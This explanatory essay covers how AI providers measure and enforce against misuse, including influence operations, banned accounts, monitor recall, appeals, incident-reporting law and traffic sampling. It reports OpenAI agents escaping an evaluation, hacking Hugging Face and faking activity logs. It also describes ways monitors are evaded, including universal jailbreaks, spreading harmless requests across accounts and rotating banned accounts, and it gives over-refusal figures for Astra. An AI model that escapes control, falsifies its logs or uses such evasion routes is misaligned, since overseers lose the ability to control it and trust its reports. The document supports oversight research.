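Investigators needed records from outside Claude to show that the sites belonged together. The operators had registered the web addresses from France within a ten-week period and hosted the sites on shared infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found signs that customers with a stake in that conflict might have paid for some of the work,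 but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles (under 4%) were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the evidence for a special interest in the country depends more on who followed and shared the network's accounts.

The investigation established that the sites and their journalists were fake, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build an audience, but the network was active by September 2025 and the report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so it had run for at least two months. Anthropic's account includes no response from LKM.

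### Measuring reach with the Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both grade influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI. It measures how far a campaign's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The six categories are roughly as follows:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
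2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the campaign's own circle.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or pass it on.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

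Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two because the articles appeared on the network's own sites and social media accounts, with no sign that they spread further. The several hundred fake commenters do not raise the category, since they are part of the campaign.

The scale ranks campaigns but does not measure the distance between them, so Category Four is not twice as bad as Category Two. It also reflects the furthest point a campaign reaches rather than its usual reach. If 999 articles go unread and a minister responds to the thousandth, the campaign can still be in Category Five. The response shows that the story got attention but not that it persuaded anyone, since the minister may have been denying it.

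Different parts of a campaign can also receive different ratings. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI gave two ratings to an Iranian operation in 2026. The articles that the operators placed in real publications under seven invented names reached Category Four, while their social media comments reached only Category Two.

### Dark Clark's reports to its managers

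OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers that Iranian case and a Russian one called Dark Clark. The Russian campaign is named after Mia Clark, an invented person whom the operators used to run a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also interfered in politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the think tank's local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

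Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports on their own activities. Many exchanges would therefore have resembled ordinary office work. A provider that counted only the propaganda its model produced would miss most of what these accounts did, including the most useful evidence.

The reports discussed staff salaries and hiring and firing decisions. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC News reporting, OpenAI concluded from this that the operators probably controlled the think tank and were not just working for it or watching it. The operators had described much of the campaign themselves, whereas investigators in the other three cases had to work out how the parts were connected. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025)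 reported an earlier example, in which a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write its own performance review. The operation's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review.

But people who write to their managers have reason to exaggerate. Dark Clark's operators even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for but had not been involved in. OpenAI therefore compared their claims with public sources and could confirm only some of them.

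In their own reports, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine, which they then used as material for hostile news stories. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI confirmed such stories appeared in Peruvian and Polish media and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* reports that OpenAI found press coverage in Ecuador that matched another school hoax, and a denial by the education ministry.

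OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, its first case at that level, because politicians in several countries had commented publicly. The rating applies to the whole campaign, much of which did not depend on ChatGPT, so it does not measure how much ChatGPT helped. The think tank published more than 60 articles, many containing original research by its local staff. OpenAI notes that the methods largely resembled those of influence operations before generative AI.

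OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who ultimately ran the operation, so nobody can calculate a rate per account, and no named party stands accused. It did report that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to part of the Wagner mercenary group's network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked a radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology. The same organisation may therefore have run both operations, in which case each company found part of its work. However, frequent questions about an organisation are weak evidence of belonging to it.

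Reach and output diverge sharply across the influence operations in the two companies' reports.

| Operation | Provider's accounts | Output reported | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM's news sites | 1 | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Election platform in Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | At least 300 false stories | 3 |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | 1 | Daily broadcasts | 4 |
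| Iran's invented journalists | Not disclosed | Nearly 100 articles | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark | Not disclosed | More than 60 think-tank articles | 5 |

LKM published well over a hundred times as many articles as Dark Clark's think tank but ended up three categories lower. An AI model makes an extra article almost free, but it does not supply readers. The radio station already had listeners, and the Iranian operators relied on the audiences of real publications. These six selected cases show that a provider cannot infer reach from output, though they are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

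Exchange counts would distort comparisons between kinds of harm even more. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges outnumber LKM's articles by about 17,000 to one. The espionage operation broke into a handful of organisations, but it would probably rank far below Alibaba's campaign on volume because it made only thousands of requests at its peak.

### How cases get into the reports

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The radio case, for example, began with a tip from a group that investigates Wagner. A campaign appears in a threat report only if one of these sources reveals it, investigators learn enough about it and the company decides to publish.

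Each of these steps favours some campaigns over others. Operators who repeat themselves are easier to detect, and those who talk about their employers are easier to identify. Three Iranian operations in Anthropic's September report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions in conversation. The reports probably under-represent more careful operators, as well as actors stopped at the first prompt by a simple filter, who leave no campaign to write about. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports what share of misuse is visible only across many records, even if every published case were of that kind.

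Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical misuse. Neither company gives a denominator, such as the number of campaigns it investigated, and each reports on its own success. Estimating how much goes undetected would require sampling traffic instead of collecting cases. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned in 2024 against reading too much into a single OpenAI report.

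Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 had a Breakout rating above 2. In 2026, OpenAI placed an operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank, at the low end of Category Three, and then placed Dark Clark in Category Five. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. The higher ratings in 2026 could mean that campaigns became more effective, or that investigators became better at finding successful campaigns or tracing their effects.

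### The 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues covers many more cases, but selection affects it too. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of such bans because there was enough detail about the accounts' activities to match them to MITRE ATT&CK.

For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques and calculated a risk score from 0 to 100. The score gives up to 35 points for the actor's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. They recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity in total. The most common use was developing malware, which they found on 560 accounts (67%), while 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one system to another inside a victim's network.

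These shares describe the selected accounts, not all attackers who use Claude. The selection probably also raises the median of 16 techniques per account, since someone who asked only two suspicious questions would seldom provide enough detail to be included.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An invented example shows that it could explain the whole rise, with no change in the attackers. Suppose that 1,000 lower-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts are active in each half, and that 20% of the lower-risk accounts end up in the data both times. If 10% of the higher-risk accounts do so in the first half, the data contain 200 lower-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share is 33%. If better detection raises that 10% to 25%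 in the second half, the data contain 200 lower-risk and 250 higher-risk accounts, and the share is 56%.

The researchers also point to an increase in requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which is consistent with a real change in behaviour. But these requests come from the same selected accounts, so better detection of advanced attacks would also increase the number observed. The risk score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change to them during the year could have shifted the scores.

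Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, but the fake-news operation in Bangladesh shows that one person can rotate through 29 accounts. If one attacker in this dataset had used 29 accounts to move through victims' networks, those accounts would be more than half of the 54 in that group.

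## Blocking a response, restricting an account, reporting an incident

All 832 accounts in that study were banned, but a provider can also respond to suspected misuse in other ways. The times in this table are rough estimates based on how soon harm could follow.

| Action | Unit | Time available | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a reply | Exchange | Seconds, before the user reads it | The user rewords the request or tries another model |
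| Pause or end a conversation | Conversation or agent's run | Seconds or minutes, before the next harmful step | A paused task can resume, but an ended one has to start again |
| Restrict an account | Account | Hours or days | The provider lifts the restriction, but the user has lost time |
| Ban an account | Account | Hours or days | The user appeals and waits |
| Remove a network | Campaign | Days or weeks | Each account holder has to appeal separately |
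| Inform the police | Person | Hours, if someone is in danger | The provider cannot take the information back |

Fast actions rest on little evidence, which is acceptable because their mistakes do little damage. Withholding a reply works when that reply would complete the harm. It does nothing against the rental fraud, where every reply is harmless on its own. The provider would have to ban accounts B and C, and preferably all the accounts in the scheme at once. If it bans them one by one, the operators notice and switch to other accounts, as Alibaba's did when Anthropic closed their first pool. But the fraud continues while the provider looks for the rest of the accounts.

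A report to the police needs evidence of a person's intentions, so reviewers usually have to read one or more whole conversations. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Its reviewers can reach that conclusion even if the user never names a target, a method and a time.

A single image of child sexual abuse is enough for a report. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. It found 12,614 of these cases by comparing uploads with known images. For the previous half-year, Anthropic counted pieces of content instead of reports, and found 5,005. One report can cover several files, so comparing the two totals does not show how much the problem grew.

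### From traffic to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes how the company reaches these decisions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

1. In higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, classifiers watch the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system stops showing text to the user until a separate check has cleared or blocked the answer.
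2. In every conversation, the two-stage monitor described earlier is at work. Its topical classifier passes sensitive content to a "safety reasoner", which sorts replies by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.
3. An account that reaches a set risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer.
4. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or suspend or ban the account.

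Reviewers look for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. In cybersecurity, that can mean repeated attempts to chain exploits (combine several software flaws into one attack). The thresholds vary by product, and OpenAI does not give them in the card.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of that activity is bound to be legitimate work. OpenAI lets users resend a blocked prompt to a less capable model, which makes a wrong block easy to correct but is safe only if the weaker model can do little harm with the same prompt.

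### Why the monitor's recall is not a catch rate

On OpenAI's difficult test set, the monitor's recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These figures are based on individual examples, so they don't measure the share of attackers or campaigns that OpenAI catches. An attacker may send many requests like those in the test, or none.

Suppose an attack needs five requests like those in the cybersecurity test, and the monitor has an independent 19.4% chance of missing each one. The chance that all five get through on the first attempt is 0.194⁵, or about one in 3,600. An attacker who repeats each request until it succeeds would need about 26 attempts on average, and the monitor would block about 21 of them. That many blocks on one account should push it over a risk threshold. Under these assumptions, OpenAI would catch far more than 80.6% of such accounts.

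OpenAI's own figures, however, suggest that the assumption of independence is wrong. In cybersecurity, the monitor catches 74.9% of examples from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If the two checks missed examples independently, at least one of them would catch about 95%. The overall figure is 80.6%. If it measures the share caught by at least one check, the prompt check adds almost nothing to the output check, probably because the examples one check misses are also hard for the other to recognise.

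The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests. These are methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. Its testers often needed only hours, though they could see the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones. Someone with a working universal jailbreak could get all five requests through and leave no blocks on the account for a reviewer to notice.

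The recall figures also leave out campaigns made up entirely of harmless requests, such as those for X, Y and Z. Monitors that compare accounts address this problem, but their recall was measured in a different kind of test.

OpenAI also reports no false-positive rate with these recall figures, so outsiders cannot work out how many flags are correct, even for single replies.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

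OpenAI says it assesses cybersecurity risk for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "at the operation and campaign level". It acknowledges that users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to cause harm. For accounts it considers higher-risk, its monitors now take in more context, and the model refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests (those that could serve either defence or attack), which it would normally answer. OpenAI trained the model to adjust this boundary, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

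When evidence is uncertain, stricter refusals are better than a ban because a wrongly suspected user loses some answers but keeps the account. However, suspicion can lead to more suspicion. A monitor that reads more of an account's history has more chances to find something that looks bad, and a user who rewords a refused question may appear to be testing the safeguards. OpenAI's description of account enforcement does not explain how an account returns to normal treatment.

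All users get a model that is harder to manipulate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts in a test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the attacks with programs instructed to defeat earlier models.

Blocking more harmful requests can also mean blocking more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra and Sol with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. If refusals were independent, a biologist who made ten such harmless requests would have a 38% chance of at least one refusal with Astra and a 10% chance with Sol.

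Astra has a second monitor, which looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. It can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can review the agent's actions and resume. Some API requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still alert the customer to one of these requests, but it can't link them into a full run or pause the run automatically. Because the monitor works while the agent is acting, some harm can occur before it intervenes.

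### How false flags add up

A rule for accounts usually counts flags over time, so small error rates accumulate. If a harmless user has *n* conversations and the monitor wrongly flags each with probability *f*, the chance of exactly *k* flags is

*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *f*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

provided that the errors are independent. With 500 conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one flag is 39%. A provider that restricted accounts after a single flag would therefore restrict two in five harmless users with that much activity. The chance of three or more flags is only about 1.4%, which makes a three-flag rule look safe.

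Among a million such users, about 14,300 (1.4%) would reach three flags by chance. If the million also included 100 attackers and all of them reached three flags, fewer than one in 100 of the accounts that reached the limit would belong to an attacker.

But the monitor tends to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as security researchers and crime novelists. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of conversations for one user in 20, and about 0.05% for everyone else. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

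| Flags in 500 conversations | Every user has the same risk | One user in 20 has a higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% | 27% |
| At least 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| At least 5 | 0.02% | 2.8% |

The three-flag rule now catches more than three times as many harmless users as it would if all users had equal risk, and about 95% of them belong to the higher-risk group. With equal risk, raising the limit to five flags would have spared almost all of these users, but here it spares less than half. An average false-positive rate would not show this difference, so a provider would have to count how many harmless accounts reach each limit.

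Heavy use has a similar effect. A harmless account with 5,000 conversations has an 88% chance of at least three flags, even if its conversations are flagged at the average rate of 0.1%. Agents can reach that volume quickly, as can a company whose customers share one API key without safety identifiers. The provider could instead judge accounts by the proportion of conversations flagged, but an attacker could lower that proportion by adding harmless conversations.

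A better rule would treat repeated flags with the same innocent explanation as one piece of evidence. Ten flags on chapters of the same novel provide little more information about the writer than one flag does. Applying this rule requires a person or an automated system to read the conversations and recognise the novel, so reducing wrongful restrictions means more intrusive review.

### Trusted access

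People who repeatedly trigger the same flag can often show why they need to. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak access, verifies individuals and organisations and gives them a less restricted service for defensive work.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the configuration for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remain after approval. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI continues to monitor approved users.

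The same figures show what researchers lose if they aren't admitted to the programmes. OpenAI is admitting people in phases, starting with a limited set of organisations. Its biology programme accepts only organisations, which excludes scientists who work alone. The programmes cover biology and cybersecurity, so they don't help novelists. Applicants also have to identify themselves, which reduces their privacy and makes access harder.

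Trusted accounts attract thieves because they can be used to get more dangerous help than ordinary accounts. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. The programme still seems the best remedy for repeated false flags on security professionals, because it replaces many automated guesses about their intentions with one decision about their work. However, a mistake in that decision can do more damage than one wrong guess.

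### Appeals at Anthropic

Appeals are open to a wider group, but they come after the harm. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can warn users or suspend or ban their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations and signing up from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. Banned users of its consumer plans can still log in to export their data, so those banned by mistake need not lose their past work.

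OpenAI's system cards explain more about the steps between a flag and a restriction, while Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of public reports, gives the total number of restrictions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

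The overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. The share of bans that were wrong could be higher, because the number of appeals was only 3.5% of the number of bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. That figure is probably far too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to. A provider could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

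The success rate of appeals tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts, but the totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Neither trusted access nor appeals helps much with small restrictions. Someone who loses an account knows there is something to appeal, but a user who gets a few more refusals each week may just conclude that the assistant isn't very good.

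### A catastrophe from a single incident

Lawmakers who require companies to report harm also have to choose a unit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with very large computing power, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

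- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers don't have to report every such risk. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

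- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

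A theft of weights or a loss of control is therefore reportable once it causes one injury. The other two forms depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), uses almost the same words. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, makes the same reference to a single incident and lists the same four forms of reportable incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the definitions of catastrophic risk match.

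California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred or from having enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That rule would not cover a user who seems to be planning a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, because the plan is not a critical safety incident. These two laws leave the company to decide whether to call the police about such a user.

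### Harm spread over many uses

The single-incident condition applies to how the harm arises and places no limit on how the actor used the model. If someone collects X, Y and Z through three accounts over several months, then seriously injures 60 people in a single chemical weapon release, the case could qualify, provided the model's help was expert-level and not available in much the same form from public sources. If the same help led to 60 separate attacks with one victim each, the case would not qualify on the natural reading.

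The condition matters even more for fraud. Suppose a scheme uses an assistant to steal $2,000 from each of a million people. The loss is $2 billion, twice the limit, but it comes from a million thefts. A prosecutor might call the whole scheme one incident, and neither law's list of terms defines "incident". The scheme would still fall outside the definition if people directed it, because the theft has to take place without meaningful human oversight. The espionage operation that Anthropic found would probably not count either, because people approved its main steps.

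Psychological harm fits the definition worst. If 60 people died over a year after a chatbot had deepened their despair, the deaths would be separate and would probably involve none of the listed conduct. A developer could know about all of them and have no duty to report under either law.

Earlier versions of both laws covered more in some respects. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version of the New York law that covered unauthorised use of a model if that use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A campaign run through false accounts might have met that test before anyone was hurt. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to the state's law limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

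The California law had an early test in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the deception the law covers, but such deception must be reported only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

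OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes proposals for closer monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These proposals would help with models that act on their own, but would not cover harm that people cause through many small uses.

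A narrow definition is reasonable because a rule that added up all injuries, regardless of when they happened or whether they were related, would eventually apply to any assistant with a billion users. Reports would then reflect little more than the product's popularity. Lawmakers could instead count related incidents together if they happened within a fixed period, such as a year. That would cover the $2 billion fraud if lawmakers also dropped the condition about human oversight.

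But the word "related" would make reporting under the law depend on record linkage. A company that searched hard for connections between accounts would find more reportable campaigns than one that kept its records apart, and so could look more dangerous. The law would therefore also need to set a minimum standard for searching that is compatible with privacy law.

Companies can also publish periodic totals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its Claude website. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes action against accounts and against individual web addresses that appear in search results. Such totals can include many small cases that would never qualify as incidents. But they count the company's actions, so a rise may mean more misuse or just more enforcement.

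## Sampling traffic and estimating what stays undetected

Enforcement totals cover only the misuse that a company has noticed. To estimate the rest, the company can draw a random sample of its traffic and have people or models check it. The simplest design is a uniform sample, in which every record has the same chance of selection. Uniform sampling works well for harm that a reviewer can recognise in a single record but badly for harm spread over many.

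### What a uniform sample misses

Suppose a campaign accounts for 50 of 10 million conversations, and a provider reviews a random 10,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 50 is 4.9%, and the chance that it contains at least two is 0.12%. If each conversation looks harmless on its own, a reviewer needs at least two to notice a connection. For an even chance of drawing at least two, the provider would have to review about 336,000 conversations, and the reviewer would then have to spot a connected pair among more than 50 billion possible pairs.

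Having more campaigns in the traffic hardly helps. If there were 200 of this size, they would make up 0.1% of all conversations, and the sample would include about ten of their conversations. Those ten would usually come from different campaigns, so a reviewer would mark each harmless and estimate the rate of harm at zero.

### Following links from a starting record

The provider can instead draw records at random and retrieve everything linked to each one. If the linkage is perfect, a single sampled conversation from the campaign leads the reviewer to the other 49, and the chance of finding the campaign rises from 0.12% to 4.9%.

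This design finds large campaigns more often than small ones, because they offer more starting points. If the provider draws *n* of *N* conversations, its chance of reaching a campaign with *s* conversations is about

π = 1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)ⁿ.

To correct for the difference, the provider counts each campaign it finds as 1/π campaigns, a method called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 starting points in 10 million conversations, for an invented mix of campaigns.

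| Conversations per campaign | Campaigns in the traffic | Chance of finding each | Found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 200 |
| 50 | 200 | 4.9% | 10 | 20.5 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 99.3% | 2 | 1.01 |

The 22 campaigns found average about 480 conversations each. After weighting, they represent about 2,200 campaigns with an average of 14 conversations. The estimate is unreliable for the smallest campaigns, since finding 13 of them by chance instead of 10 would add 600 to the total.

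The weights also depend on how conversations are linked. If the provider's software splits a campaign of 50 conversations into five groups of ten, it will tend to count five small campaigns instead of one. Following links also reduces users' privacy. If each starting conversation led to 20 others, reviewers would open 210,000 conversations, nearly all of them from innocent people.

### Estimating a monitor's misses

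Weights also let reviewers concentrate on suspicious records without distorting the estimate. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 600 harmful, which implies about 6,000 among all those flagged. They also check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find two harmful. Each of those two stands for 999 unflagged conversations, so the monitor missed about 2,000 harmful ones and its recall is about 75%.

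However, this estimate rests on only two cases, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 7,200, which puts recall between 45% and 96%. The estimate also covers only harm that reviewers can recognise in a single conversation.

Reviewers who check only flagged records learn how many flags are correct but nothing about what the monitor missed. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on outside collections of conversations and checked only the flagged replies by hand, so they could not estimate recall or how common the behaviours were.

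Every harmful record needs some chance of being selected, because weighting can't correct for records that are never sampled. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues use has the same requirement. Their unsafe version of a model must be able to produce every answer the original can, and they ensure this by blending the original into it. A provider can do something similar by always sampling some records from accounts that look entirely innocent. If it reviewed only accounts with at least one flag, it would never sample the rental fraud.

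### How much heavy users count

The unit a provider samples determines how much of the sample comes from heavy users. Suppose 90 of every 100 accounts have two conversations a week of five prompts each, and the other ten have 20 conversations a week of 50 prompts each. The heavy users would supply 10% of a sample of accounts, 53% of a sample of conversations and 92% of a sample of prompts.

A provider can correct for this if it knows each record's chance of selection. For example, reviewers might draw accounts at random and read one random prompt from each. To estimate the failure rate per prompt, they would have to weight each result by the number of prompts the account sent. Without the weights, a prompt from a light user would count 100 times as much as it should relative to one from a heavy user.

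### What a clustered sample is worth

Reviewers often read whole conversations, because they need the context anyway. But turns from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so the twentieth tells a reviewer less than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. At a ρ of 0, they are no more alike than turns from different conversations, and at 1 they all get the same verdict. When failures are rare, a ρ of 0.3 means roughly that if one turn fails, any other turn in that conversation has a 30% chance of failing too.

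Suppose reviewers read 10,000 turns in conversations of 20 turns each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the sample is only about as precise as 1,500 independent turns. If 1% of the turns failed, the margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 10,000 independent turns.

Reading more turns from the same conversations would add little precision. However long the conversations are, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of conversations divided by ρ, which here is 500/0.3, or about 1,670 independent turns. Reviewers could match the current sample's precision by reading one turn from each of 1,500 conversations.

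The clustering that Akpinar and colleagues found gives a rough idea of ρ in practice. If 2% of replies overall encouraged attachment, their factor of 7.3 for that behaviour would mean a correlation of about 0.13 between neighbouring replies. With about nine replies per conversation, the design effect would be about 2, so the 6,237 replies in their data would give about as much precision as 3,100 independent ones. The loss of precision could be smaller, because replies further apart are probably less alike.

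Even a tiny correlation matters for very active accounts. If one API customer supplies 5,000 conversations and the correlation ρ between them is 0.01, the design effect is 51, so those conversations give about as much information as 98 independent ones.

### When a sample contains no failures

If reviewers find no failures, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* independent prompts, this means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

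*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 10,000 independent prompts, the bound is 0.03%. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a rate at that bound would mean 5.4 million bad replies a week.

If the 10,000 prompts come from 500 conversations, the provider has a sample of 500 independent conversations, and the upper bound is 0.6% of conversations. If those conversations come from only 50 accounts, the bound is about 6% of accounts. Clustering also raises the upper bound per prompt, from 0.03% to about 0.2% at a ρ of 0.3, and to 0.6% if every prompt in a bad conversation fails.

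A clean uniform sample gives almost no information about campaigns. The 10 million conversations could contain nearly 2,500 campaigns of 50 conversations each, or 1.2% of all traffic, and a sample of 10,000 would still have a 5% chance of including no two conversations from the same campaign. If reviewers followed perfect links from every sampled conversation to the rest of its campaign and found nothing, the upper bound would be about 60 such campaigns.

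### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A company can also use sampled traffic to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades only that reply. After the release, the researchers grade real traffic the same way and compare the failure rates. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of failure.

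The forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 comes from such a simulation. OpenAI gives a median error factor of 1.2, based on comparing simulated GPT-5.5 replies with real GPT-5.5 traffic. This factor measures how well the replay reproduces a model already in use, not how accurate the forecast is. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for forecasts across several launches. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate at about 5.7 or 12.9 per 100,000 turns.

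All the earlier forecasts for harassment were too low. The figures below are violations per 100,000 turns. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

| Model | Forecast | Rate after release | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |

With the same bias, a forecast of 8.6 would mean a real rate of about 15 to 17. OpenAI has since changed the simulation considerably, so the bias may have shrunk or disappeared.

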